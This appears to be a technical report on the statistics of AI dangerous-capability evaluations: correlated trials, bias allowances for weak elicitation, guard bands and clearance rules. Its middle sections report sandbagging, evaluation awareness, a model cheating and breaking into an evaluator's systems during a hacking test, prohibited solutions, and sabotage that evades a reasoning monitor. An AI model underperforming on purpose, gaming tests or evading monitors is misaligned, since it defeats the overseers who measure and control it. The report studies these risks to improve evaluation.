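Suppose the limit is 50% and a model succeeds in 460 of 1,000 attempts spread across 100 tasks. A tester who ignores the correlation between attempts at the same task gets an upper 95% bound of 48.6% and clears the model. The correct bound is 52.1%, which is above the limit, so the tester should not clear it. A tester who ignores the correlation would clear a model exactly at the limit 24% of the time instead of 5%.

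Extra runs of the same tasks soon add little information, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of tasks divided by ρ. Anthropic's long-form virology evaluation has two tasks, so if ρ were 0.5, even unlimited runs would give no more information than four independent trials.

A ρ of 0.5 is realistic. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran models up to 64 times per question and found ρ values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts. For a fixed budget, they advise adding questions before adding runs. However, one of their confidence interval formulas divides by the total number of runs, which does not account for the correlation they measured.

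Repeated grading has the same weakness. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same language model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

Different tasks can also be correlated if they share a source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a ρ of 0.74 between mathematics problems written from the same template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates and 2.7 points when they came from 100. Software tasks from the same code repository had a ρ of only about 0.04, but even this matters when many tasks share a repository. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

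### Clustered errors, the bootstrap and hierarchical models

A clustered standard error estimates the effect of correlation from the results. The tester subtracts the overall average from each result, adds up the differences within each task or source (the cluster), and squares each cluster's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of results. Unrelated differences within a cluster mostly cancel, but correlated ones tend to have the same sign, which makes the cluster's total larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied this method to Anthropic models. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

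The cluster bootstrap gives a similar answer by simulation. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) tested each model on 15 tasks with five runs per task. It then drew 15 tasks at random from this set, allowing repeats and keeping all five runs of each, and recalculated the success rate. It did this 10,000 times and used the spread of the results as the interval. Intervals calculated as if every attempt were independent were typically about 1.5 times narrower.

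Both methods need a fair number of clusters. In Qiu's mathematics experiment, 95% intervals from the cluster bootstrap contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. For software tasks, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories. With one repository the rate was 0%, because every resample contained only that repository.

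With so few clusters, ρ has to be estimated from other data. Qiu estimated it from other questions or earlier systems, then widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to 93–98% for average success rates, but only to 76–85% for success in 16 attempts on the most concentrated designs. An earlier model's ρ can also be too low for a new one. On GAIA's hardest questions, Mustahsan and colleagues found a ρ of 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5. With ten runs per task, using GPT-4o's value for GPT-5 would make the standard error 25% too small.

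A hierarchical model jointly estimates each task's success rate and how widely the rates vary between tasks. It pulls the estimate for a task with little data towards the average of the others. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, provides such models for AI evaluations. Hong and colleagues used a hierarchical model in their laboratory trial, with a term for each participant's skill because the same people attempted several tasks. The trial had only five tasks, which give little information about how much an AI model's effect varies between tasks, so the answer depends more on the prior.

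### Error bars on small test sets

Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against this for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In its simulations with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The ordinary bootstrap also fell short. With clustered questions and little data, clustered standard errors failed too, and only a Bayesian hierarchical model gave the right coverage at every size. That comparison favoured the hierarchical model, because the data were simulated from the same model and prior that the analysis assumed. Even when the prior did not match the data, the Bayesian methods generally did at least as well as the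 usual ones.

For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an improved approximation for success rates, and consider the exact interval too wide. This is good advice for reporting a score, but a rule-out test must not exceed its stated error rate when a model is exactly at the limit. With the one-sided Wilson bound, a model would pass against a 1% limit after 268 attempts without a success, while the exact test requires 299. A model with a true success rate of exactly 1% would then pass 6.8% of the time.

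### This list of tasks or the wider class

The size of the error also depends on what the score describes. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the success rate on a fixed list of questions, and generalized accuracy is the rate across a wider population of similar questions. More runs on the same questions can make the error in benchmark accuracy as small as the tester likes, but they cannot remove the error in generalized accuracy that comes from testing only some of the possible questions.

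*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) simulates 20 tasks with 20 runs each and an average success rate of 48.25%. The standard error is 2.0 points for these 20 tasks and 7.3 points for the population they came from. Treating all 400 runs as independent gives 2.5 points, which is wrong for both. Against a limit of 55%, the upper bound is 51.5% for these 20 tasks and 60.3% for the population, so the tester can say that the model is below the limit on these tasks but not on the population.

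A safety claim usually needs the wider figure, because a capability threshold describes a kind of activity, such as helping novices make biological weapons, and an attacker may choose a task that isn't on the developer's list. Some researchers treat the list as the whole population. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) calls this natural in AI evaluation and auditing, where testers often build the evaluation set in advance. Treating the list this way suits a narrow question, such as whether retraining changed a model's success rate on those tasks.

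Even the wider error is too small if the tasks are unrepresentative. The formula assumes that testers drew the tasks at random from the population, but in practice they choose tasks that are available, safe to run and easy to grade. If the mix is wrong in a known way, testers can reweight the results. Hait distinguishes the mix of tasks that defines the claim from the mix that testers sampled. Suppose a model succeeds on 40% of 80 planning tasks and 70% of 20 troubleshooting tasks. Its average is 46%, which is below a 50% limit, but if a real attack relied equally on both kinds of task, the relevant rate would be 55%, which is above it.

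### When every test must pass

Developers usually test several abilities. Suppose a developer runs five rule-out tests, each with a 5% error rate, and will clear a model only if it passes all of them. If the model is above the limit on even one ability, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that ability's test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all five. This holds even if the results are correlated, so the tests need no correction for multiple testing. Hait traces this result, the intersection-union principle, to Berger (1982).

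Requiring a model to pass every test reduces power. If a model is below all five limits and each test has 90% power, it passes five independent tests only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. Raising this to 90% requires about 98% power on each test, which takes roughly 58% more attempts per test. The loss of power is usually smaller because a model tends to pass or fail tests of related abilities together.

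A correction is needed when a report makes a separate claim about each ability. If a model is exactly at the limit on ten abilities, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent tests will wrongly show an ability to be below its limit. A developer that publishes only the tests that the model passed is making separate claims, even if it never clears the model as a whole.

### When one pass is enough

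Passing one test could sometimes be enough to clear a model. If making a weapon requires five steps and the model cannot help with one of them, it cannot help with the whole process. But if passing any one of the five tests clears the model, a model that is at the limit on all five steps has five chances to pass by luck.

| Independent tests | Chance that a safe model passes all, at 90% power each | Chance that a model at every limit passes at least one, at 5% each | Error rate per test that keeps the total at 5% or less |
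|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 59% | 23% | 1% |
| 10 | 35% | 40% | 0.5% |

The last column is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. It works however the tests are correlated. Simes's method is less strict. With five tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 1%, the next with 2%, and so on up to 5%, and clears the model if any p-value is at or below its cutoff. If the two smallest p-values are 1.5% and 1.8%, the model fails under Bonferroni but passes under Simes. Passing under Simes shows only that the model is below at least one limit, not which one, and strong negative correlation between the tests can raise the error rate above the permitted level.

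The chance of wrongly clearing a model grows when a developer tries several benchmarks for one ability and reports the one that clears it, much as it does when a tester checks the results repeatedly as data come in.

### Corrections that hide a danger

An uplift trial usually assumes by default that the model gives no help, so a significant result is an alarm. Correcting for several outcomes reduces false alarms but also makes real dangers harder to detect. Suppose a trial has a 95% chance of detecting a dangerous uplift on one outcome at the 5% significance level. If it measures five outcomes and applies a Bonferroni correction, that chance falls to about 85%, so the trial misses the danger three times as often. If the chance were 50% before the correction, it would fall to about 27%.

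Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want lenient corrections in uplift studies. They ask researchers to report raw and corrected p-values with full effect sizes and intervals, so readers can see any warning signs the correction removed. The argument against leniency is that uncorrected trials produce too many false alarms. With 20 independent outcomes and no uplift, at least one would be significant at the 5% level 64% of the time, and a developer that sees an alarm after most trials may stop taking alarms seriously.

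Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive Bonferroni and Simes corrections for safety tests, but they start from the presumption that the model has the dangerous ability. Their corrections make it harder to declare an ability absent, which helps avoid wrongly clearing a model. Whether a stricter test protects the public therefore depends on the starting presumption. Developers can apply a correction to claims that an ability is absent and still treat an uncorrected sign of uplift as a reason to run a larger trial on that outcome.

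### The highest score across snapshots

Anthropic called its use of the highest score from any Opus 4.6 snapshot "a conservative approach". In a rule-out test, this means every snapshot must pass. The rule needs no correction for multiple tests, but it makes safe models harder to clear. With 100 attempts per snapshot and a 50% limit, a snapshot with a true rate of 40% passes 62% of the time, while four such snapshots all pass only 15% of the time if their results are independent.

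Taking the highest score does not replace the statistical test, though. If four snapshots are all at the limit, the highest of their scores will be under 50% only about 4% of the time. But if just one is at the limit and the others are far below it, the highest score will be under 50% about 46% of the time, the same as if the developer had tested that snapshot alone, so each snapshot still has to score 41 or lower.

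In a rule-in test, using the highest score from several snapshots causes more false alarms. If four snapshots are all exactly at the limit, at least one will score 59 or more about 17% of the time, compared with 4% for a single snapshot. A developer can correct for the number of snapshots, or rerun the highest-scoring one on fresh attempts and use only the new score.

The number of snapshots also affects comparisons between models. With 100 attempts per snapshot and true rates near 50%, the highest score among four equally able snapshots averages about 5 points above the true rate, and the highest among eight averages about 7 points above it. A new model with eight snapshots would therefore appear about 2 points more capable than an equally able predecessor with four, a difference that is much of a 5-point margin. Testing more snapshots doesn't correct for the choice of tasks, because an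 unusually hard list lowers every snapshot's score.

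## Errors that more trials do not remove

An unusually hard task list lowers a model's score by about the same amount each time testers use it. Statisticians call this consistent error a bias. A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation between repeats. With more attempts, it therefore shrinks around the average score on this test, which may be far from the model's real ability.

Suppose the limit is a 50% success rate on a task. A model could succeed 55% of the time, but with the testers' prompts it succeeds only 40% of the time. The rule-out test wrongly clears this model 62% of the time with 100 attempts, 99% of the time with 400, and almost always with 1,000. More attempts reduce the standard error but not the 15-point bias. The typical total error is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error, which is √(15² + 4.9²), or 15.8 points, for 100 attempts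 and 15.1 points for 1,000.

### Weak elicitation

In one of Anthropic's tests for Opus 4.6, the model had to speed up a kernel (a small, heavily used piece of code). The threshold was a 300-fold speedup, which Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. The model reached 427-fold with a new scaffold, more than double its result under the standard set-up. The standard result was therefore below 214-fold, closer to the 200-fold speedup that Anthropic equates with eight hours of work than to the threshold.

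A tester with only the standard scaffold could have reported a precise but wrong result. Anthropic ran 30 trials of each evaluation in this group. If 30 standard runs had averaged 190-fold with a standard deviation of 20 (figures assumed here), the 95% interval for the average would have been about 183 to 197. Another thousand runs would have narrowed the interval without moving it towards 427-fold. Anthropic took the 427-fold result as a sign that current tools, rather than fundamental limits of the model, were holding back some of its ability.

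An older, more extreme case is a 2024 test in which GPT-4 Turbo tried to exploit a common type of memory flaw. It at first succeeded on 5% of the flaws. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* reports that a new scaffold raised this to 71% with one attempt per flaw, and to 100% with several.

Testers sometimes notice that they have under-elicited a model. Anthropic tried to measure whether Opus 4.6 could take harmful actions so rarely that pre-release testing would miss them. It found the model "clearly under-elicited", enough to undermine its confidence in the results, and had no other test of that ability ready.

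Bias can also make a score too high. In two parts of a kernel evaluation, Opus 4.6 consistently used solutions that the instructions prohibited. If a grader gives credit for such solutions, more runs will not correct the score.

### Deliberate underperformance and awareness of being tested

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, perhaps to avoid the safeguards that a high score would trigger. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a report by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but that there was not yet evidence of them trying to do so spontaneously.

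To sandbag only in tests, a model has to recognise them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reported that in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure comes from the work behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

The 96% counts episodes in which Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested. It does not mean that the model underperformed or otherwise acted differently as a result in any of them. The test was also an alignment evaluation, which examines what a model chooses to do, whereas a capability test measures what it can do. A model that knows it is taking a capability test may still try its best. But the figure does mean that testers can't rely on a model like this being unaware of the test.

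Knowing how often a model suspects a test is not enough to estimate its true success rate, because the estimate also depends on how often the model then fails deliberately. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of attempts at a dangerous task and deliberately fails in a share *s* of those, regardless of whether it would otherwise have succeeded. Its measured success rate is then its true rate multiplied by 1 − 0.96*s*. If the measured rate is 40%, the true rate is 40.4% when *s* is 1% and 44% when *s* is 10%, and it exceeds a 50% limit only when *s* is above about 21%.

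Anthropic's figures raise the same difficulty. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts in Anthropic's automated behavioural audit scored high for awareness of being tested, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A high score is supposed to mean that the awareness shaped a concrete choice, but cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how behaviour changed, or in which direction. The 43% and the 96% come from different tests with different definitions, so they don't show a trend.

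Two experiments in November 2026 did measure an effect, though on behaviour rather than dangerous ability. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar real use. All six succeeded less often in the evaluations, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was being evaluated produced no significant change, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions.

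peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed (57% to 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and it concerns a single environment. The results may fit with those of Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line hints at what the test measures. They also suggest that one generation of models can be insensitive to such a line and the next strongly affected, so a check on an older model may not hold for its successor.

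In one of two checks for sandbagging in Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher reviewed those it flagged. They found no explicit sandbagging. By the exact bound for a clean result, at most 0.3% of such transcripts contain sandbagging that this procedure would catch. The bound does not cover sandbagging that leaves no trace in the text, and that gap may be growing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the UK AISI post, finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. For example, recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

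In the second check, Anthropic looked for tasks on which later snapshots did clearly worse than earlier ones, as they might if the model had learned to sandbag during training. This check did not depend on what the model wrote. Anthropic found eight such tasks among about 200 and could explain six, three of them by refusals that disappeared in the helpful-only version. The other two were weapons-related, and a brief investigation suggested harmless causes but gave no clear explanation. This check would miss a model that had underperformed equally in every snapshot.

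### Test tasks that differ from the real danger

Even when a model performs at its full ability, the test may measure the wrong task. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* contrasts two results in biology. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models had no significant effect on whether participants completed the core tasks. That trial was too small to rule out a doubling, but the contrast suggests that a written test may overstate how much a model would help a novice in the laboratory. Recruiting more people to write protocols would make the 4.7 estimate more precise, but it would not show how much models help with laboratory work.

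A substitute task can also understate the danger. A real attacker may find an approach the testers did not think of, or choose an easier target than the one in the test.

In the worst case, the task measures nothing. UK AISI accidentally misconfigured one hacking test so that it was impossible to solve. Any model would have scored zero, and 299 failures would have appeared to show a success rate below 1%. The tested model's behavior was better evidence of its hacking skills than its score, because it kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into the institute's evaluation systems.

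### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that further gains in ability hardly change their scores. A score of 98% on 500 tasks has a standard error of only 0.6 points, compared with 2.2 points for a score of 50%. The error is small because the test lacks tasks hard enough to separate one strong model from another.

Saturation is most harmful in comparisons. If the reference scores 98%, no model can beat it by more than 2 points, so with enough attempts every new model will pass a noninferiority test with a 5-point margin. This is an extreme case of poor assay sensitivity.

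A model that saturates a rule-out test scores far above the rule-out line, so the test does not wrongly clear it but is no longer useful. Opus 4.6 saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, and Anthropic wrote that they no longer helped to rule out the next level of autonomy. The company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. That evidence has errors too, since the staff's estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Anthropic described the result as a "gray zone" in which the distance to the threshold was unclear.

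### Estimating a bias allowance

A bias allowance is an amount added to a measured score to account for errors like these. For a rule-out test, the tester adds the allowance to the usual upper bound. The table shows this calculation for a model that succeeds in 40% of attempts.

| Attempts | Upper 95% bound | With a 5-point allowance | With a 10-point allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48.7% | 53.7% | 58.7% |
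| 1,000 | 42.6% | 47.6% | 52.6% |
| 10,000 | 40.8% | 45.8% | 50.8% |

With a limit of 50% and a 5-point allowance, the tester needs more than 100 attempts. With a 10-point allowance, the tester cannot clear a model that scores 40%, however many attempts it makes, and has to improve the elicitation instead. In a rule-in test, the tester subtracts an allowance from the lower bound to cover errors that make scores too high, such as leaked answers. The two allowances can differ.

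A developer can estimate the allowance from the gains that earlier models made after release. For each model, the developer compares the score at release with the best score anyone later got from the same weights on the same tasks. Suppose the gains for six models were 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 and 14 points. The average, 6.5, would have been too small for two of the six. If the next model resembles the earlier ones, there is a 1 in 7 chance that its gain will exceed all of theirs. Reducing that chance to 1 in 20 would take records for 19 models, more than most developers have. The allowance should also cover a stated period, such as the time until the next full evaluation, because tools keep improving.

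A developer with few records can compare scaffolds on the current model. Suppose testers run 200 tasks with both the standard scaffold and a stronger one. The stronger scaffold solves 27 tasks that the standard one fails, and fails 11 that the standard one solves. The gain is 16 tasks in 200, or 8 points, and the formula for paired tasks gives a standard error of 3.0 points. If the standard scaffold scored 40% in a separate run of 1,000 independent attempts, the estimate with better elicitation is 48%, and its upper bound is

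40 + 8 + 1.645 × √(1.55² + 3.0²) ≈ 53.6%.

Increasing the main test to 10,000 attempts would lower this only to 53.0%, because most of the remaining uncertainty is in the gain. Running more tasks with both scaffolds would help more. The calculation would still leave out untried scaffolds.

Testers can also give the model an advantage it would not have in practice. In a sabotage test, Opus 4.6 completed a harmful side task without being caught 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, and 46% of the time when it had a hidden scratchpad for planning. Anthropic treats 46% as an approximate upper bound. The 28-point gap is a generous allowance, since real users would not normally give the model a hidden scratchpad.

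Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task, gives a fourth estimate. It can also bring out an ability that the model is hiding. But it needs examples, and none exist for a kind of attack that humans have not yet discovered. Whether to count the whole gain depends on whether the attacker could fine-tune the model. An attacker who steals the weights could, but one who only sends prompts may not be able to.

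An allowance in percentage points can be misleading when scores are low. A scaffold that raises success from 40% to 50% multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. For a model at 5%, the same multiplier gives 7.3%, while adding 10 points gives 15%. Neither allowance would have been enough for GPT-4 Turbo, whose rise from 5% to 71% multiplied the odds by about 47.

### The objection that the allowance is guesswork

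These numbers are uncertain because past gains come from models that may differ from the new one, and a comparison of scaffolds covers only those that testers thought to build. A developer could also choose an allowance small enough to get the verdict it wants, or a regulator could choose one so large that no model would ever pass.

The usual reply is that leaving the allowance out sets it to zero. Zero is also a guess, and usually a worse one, because it assumes that nobody will ever get more out of the model than the testers did. The kernel result shows how wrong that assumption can be. This is a good reason to include an allowance, but it doesn't justify any particular figure, so the developer still has to explain how it chose the number and commit to it before the results arrive.

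The developer can also report the smallest bias that would overturn the verdict. With 400 successes in 1,000 attempts, the upper confidence bound on the success rate is 42.6%, which is 7.4 percentage points below a limit of 50%. Readers who think better prompts could add 10 points will know not to accept the clearance, whatever allowance for bias the developer chose.

Developers can make allowances less of a guess by checking them afterwards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a study from OpenAI, similarly compares misbehaviour rates estimated before release with those seen in real use. For dangerous abilities, a developer could record how often later scores exceeded the widened bound. If that happened for four of the last ten models, the allowance was too small.

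### Inability arguments near the threshold

An inability argument is the claim that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. UK AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, written with the Centre for the Governance of AI before 2025, presents one for hacking. It divides the risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and focuses on the easiest ones, since a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. It then chooses test tasks to represent each scenario and explains why the tests are adequate.

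The institute argued that confidence in such a case should fall as scores approach the threshold. Near the threshold, it matters more whether the tasks represent the real danger, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model is sandbagging. Sampling theory alone doesn't account for these problems. With enough attempts, a score 1 point below the threshold can be as statistically significant as one 30 points below, even though a 10-point underestimate would reverse only the first conclusion.

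Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put part of this argument into a formula. They rank tests by the level of danger each can detect and use the highest level detected as the estimate, which can never be above the true level. The sensitivity of the tests, *r*, is the rate of detection per unit of danger. If *r* is the same at every level and the model is far from the bottom of the scale, the estimate is too low by 1/*r* on average. The chance of missing a model a distance *d* above the threshold is e^(−*rd*), so the tests miss 14% of models one unit above it when *r* = 2 and 61% when *r* = 0.5. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that *r* is usually hard to measure.

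*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* drew a stronger conclusion the same year: evaluations can set only lower bounds on ability. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation is as good as it could be, and a model that narrowly fails every part of a task might pick up what it lacks from information in its prompt. The paper allowed an exception in principle for misuse. If evaluators are better than any attacker at drawing out dangerous abilities, their failure to do so is informative. This exception requires keeping the weights secure, and it does not cover a model that acts on its own and uses abilities its testers never found.

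Later work has narrowed the claim that a test has to support, without refuting the argument. The exact tests of Bukkapatnam and Karuturi bound a model's success rate under stated conditions, and a bias allowance extends that bound to a stated amount of better elicitation. Neither bounds what unlimited elicitation effort could achieve. Developers now acknowledge some of the remaining doubt. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

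UK AISI had expected that more capable models would need arguments about safeguards as well as about what the models cannot do. Anthropic moved in that direction with Opus 4.6, which it still judged to be below its threshold for automated research. It also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage and the safeguards against it, so that Anthropic's compliance would not depend on a difficult judgment about what the model could do.

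## Decision rules for results close to a threshold

After widening a confidence interval by the bias allowance, an evaluator can compare it with the limit. If the whole interval lies on one side of the limit, the model is on that side of the evaluation threshold. If the interval contains the limit, the result is in the middle zone, and the evaluator needs a rule for what to do next.

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) applies the same three outcomes to a smaller decision, whether a language model's answers to a single question are false too often. A system samples answers until it can tell whether the rate of false ones is within a limit. It needs few samples for questions far over the limit, but many for questions close to it, and some of these may stay undecided. The system then gives no answer. A developer with an undecided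 safety test has a harder choice, because holding back a whole model has far greater consequences than leaving one question unanswered.

### Guard bands

Laboratories that check products against a specification have the same problem. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from OIML, the international body for legal metrology, starts with the simplest rule, which is to accept every item whose measured value is within the limit. For an item measured right at the limit, that rule can be wrong half the time. A guard band moves the acceptance line away from the limit, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

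In guarded acceptance, the decision line is on the safe side of the limit, so an item passes only if its measurement is inside the limit by a margin. In guarded rejection, the line is on the unsafe side, so inspectors reject an item only on clear evidence that it breaks the limit. OIML's example of guarded rejection is a speed limit of 100 km/h, enforced with a radar whose standard error is 2% of the speed. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police need a reading 3.09 standard errors over the limit, which is 100/(1 − 0.02 × 3.09), or about 107 km/h. A rule-out test is a form of guarded acceptance, and a rule-in test is a form of guarded rejection.

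Guarded acceptance rejects many good items. In another of OIML's examples, 90 of every 100 resistors from a machine meet the specification. Inspection with a guard band accepts 84, of which about one is faulty, so the share of faulty resistors among those sold falls from 10% to about 1%. It rejects the other 16, of which seven (44%) are good.

ILAC, the global association of laboratory accreditation bodies, defines four verdicts in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019). With a guard band on each side of the limit, a result can be a pass, a conditional pass (within the limit but inside the guard band), a conditional fail (over the limit but inside the guard band) or a fail. Close to the limit, either conditional verdict can be wrong up to half the time. ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before measuring, because the same result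 can pass with a narrow guard band and fail with a wide one. A guard band of two standard errors keeps the risk of false acceptance below 2.5%, and a band of about 1.66 standard errors keeps it below 5%.

AI evaluators have to adapt these rules in two ways. OIML assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every known significant systematic error. Evaluators can seldom correct for weak elicitation, so their guard band has to include the bias allowance as well as the sampling error. They also need to check whether the limit already allows for error. ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), a standard for judging conformity, advises against building measurement uncertainty into the limit itself. If a developer has lowered a limit from 60% to 50% to allow for weak elicitation, subtracting a bias allowance from the 50% would count the same error twice.

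### A worked clearance rule

For a rule-out test, the evaluator can clear the model only if

score + 1.645 × standard error + bias allowance < limit.

Suppose the limit is 50%, the test has 200 independent trials and the allowance is 5 points. A score of 39% has a standard error of √(0.39 × 0.61/200), or 3.4 points, so the left side is 39 + 5.7 + 5 = 49.7 and the model clears. At 40%, the left side is 50.7 and the model does not clear. The model can therefore have at most 78 successes and still clear, which makes the guard band about 11 points wide. An exact calculation lowers the maximum to 77.

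If weak elicitation lowers the measured success rate by exactly 5 percentage points, a model with a true rate of 50% succeeds in 45% of trials, and the rule clears it about 5% of the time. If elicitation doesn't lower the rate at all, the rule clears the same model only about 0.1% of the time. If a model succeeds in 40% of trials on average, the rule clears it 41% of the time, and if it succeeds in 35%, the rule clears it 90% of the time.

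With 1,000 trials the line rises to about 42%, but the allowance keeps it below 45% no matter how many trials are run. Correlation between trials lowers the line. If the 200 trials carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the model would have to score 37% or less.

With a 2-point allowance for errors that inflate scores, a rule-in verdict requires a score of at least 58%. The middle zone then runs from 79 to 115 successes.

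ILAC would call a score of 45% a conditional pass, but this label could mislead readers of a safety report. If imperfect elicitation lowers scores by 5 points, a model exactly at the limit has a 91% chance of scoring under 50% and so getting a pass or a conditional pass. It is safer to report every score between the two lines as undecided.

### Safeguards by default

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company has since replaced, required Anthropic to treat a model as having passed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. The company would then add the stronger safeguards while checking that the model had not also reached the next threshold. Even if Anthropic judged a model to be just below the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training until the stronger safeguards were in place.

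This default protects people while the question is open, and the developer can reverse it if better evidence later clears the model. But the developer will add safeguards to many models that don't need them. Under the rule in the worked example, a model that succeeds in 40% of trials would get unneeded safeguards 59% of the time.

The default also assumes that the developer can put the safeguards in place quickly. If that was not possible, Anthropic's policy allowed interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some responses, using a weaker model for the dangerous subject or making automated monitoring more sensitive. If those were not enough, the company would withdraw the model. A developer that expects a close result should therefore build the safeguards before the test.

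### Extending the test

When a model scores 40% and would have been cleared at 39%, a natural response is to run more trials. ISO recommends a two-stage procedure in which the laboratory measures again only if the interval from the first measurement includes the limit, and then combines the two results. ISO says that this gives acceptable items close to the limit a better chance of passing, but slightly raises the chance that unacceptable ones pass.

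Extending the test only after a failure raises the chance of a false clearance, because the extra trials can turn a failure into a pass but are never run on a model that passed by luck. If a model exactly at the limit scores 40% in the first 200 trials, it has an 18% chance of clearing after another 200.

The table shows the overall chance of clearing a model at the limit, again assuming that weak elicitation costs it 5 points.

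| Procedure | Chance of a false clearance |
|---|---|
| 200 trials, no extension | 5% |
| 200 more trials only after a score from 39.5% to 42%, then the usual rule for 400 | 7% |
| 200 more trials after any failure, then the usual rule for 400 | 8% |
| 200 more trials after any failure, counting only the new ones | 10% |
| Planned extension: clear at 76 or fewer in 200, otherwise at 161 or fewer in 400 | just under 5% |

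In the last row, the developer plans the extension in advance and uses stricter cutoffs at both stages. The first cutoff falls from 78 successes to 76, but a model below the limit is more likely to pass overall. A model that succeeds in 38% of trials passes 64% of the time with 200 trials and no extension, and 85% of the time with the planned extension, which takes fewer than 300 trials on average.

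Confidence sequences let developers add trials they hadn't planned, but a model must score lower to be cleared. After 200 trials, it would need a score of about 33% or lower under the simple version based on a uniform spread of bets. With any method, the extra trials should use new tasks where possible, since repeating the old ones adds little information.

### When more testing is worth its cost

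OIML says that a good measurement strategy balances the cost of reducing uncertainty against the benefit of knowing the true value with more certainty. To calculate that benefit, which is the most the test is worth, an evaluator can subtract the expected cost of the best decision after the test from the expected cost of the best decision now.

Suppose unneeded safeguards would cost $10 million and a false clearance would do harm worth $200 million, so that clearing the model is the cheaper choice only if the chance that it is above the threshold is less than about 5%. A new test of about 360 trials would clear 85% of models that are below the threshold and 5% of those that are above. (These figures fit models that succeed in 38% and 45% of trials.)

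If the evaluator puts the chance that this model is above the threshold at 20%, clearing it now has an expected cost of 0.2 × $200 million, or $40 million. Adding safeguards has an expected cost of 0.8 × $10 million, or $8 million, so safeguards are the better choice without further testing.

The test can still produce two kinds of error. A model above the threshold may pass, with an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.05 × 200 = $2 million. Or a model below the threshold may fail and get safeguards it doesn't need, with an expected cost of 0.8 × 0.15 × 10 = $1.2 million. The total is $3.2 million, which makes the test worth up to $4.8 million.

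| Chance that the model is above | Best decision now | Expected cost now | Expected cost with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Clear | $2.0 million | $1.6 million | $0.4 million |
| 5% | Add safeguards | $9.5 million | $1.9 million | $7.6 million |
| 20% | Add safeguards | $8.0 million | $3.2 million | $4.8 million |
| 40% | Add safeguards | $6.0 million | $4.9 million | $1.1 million |
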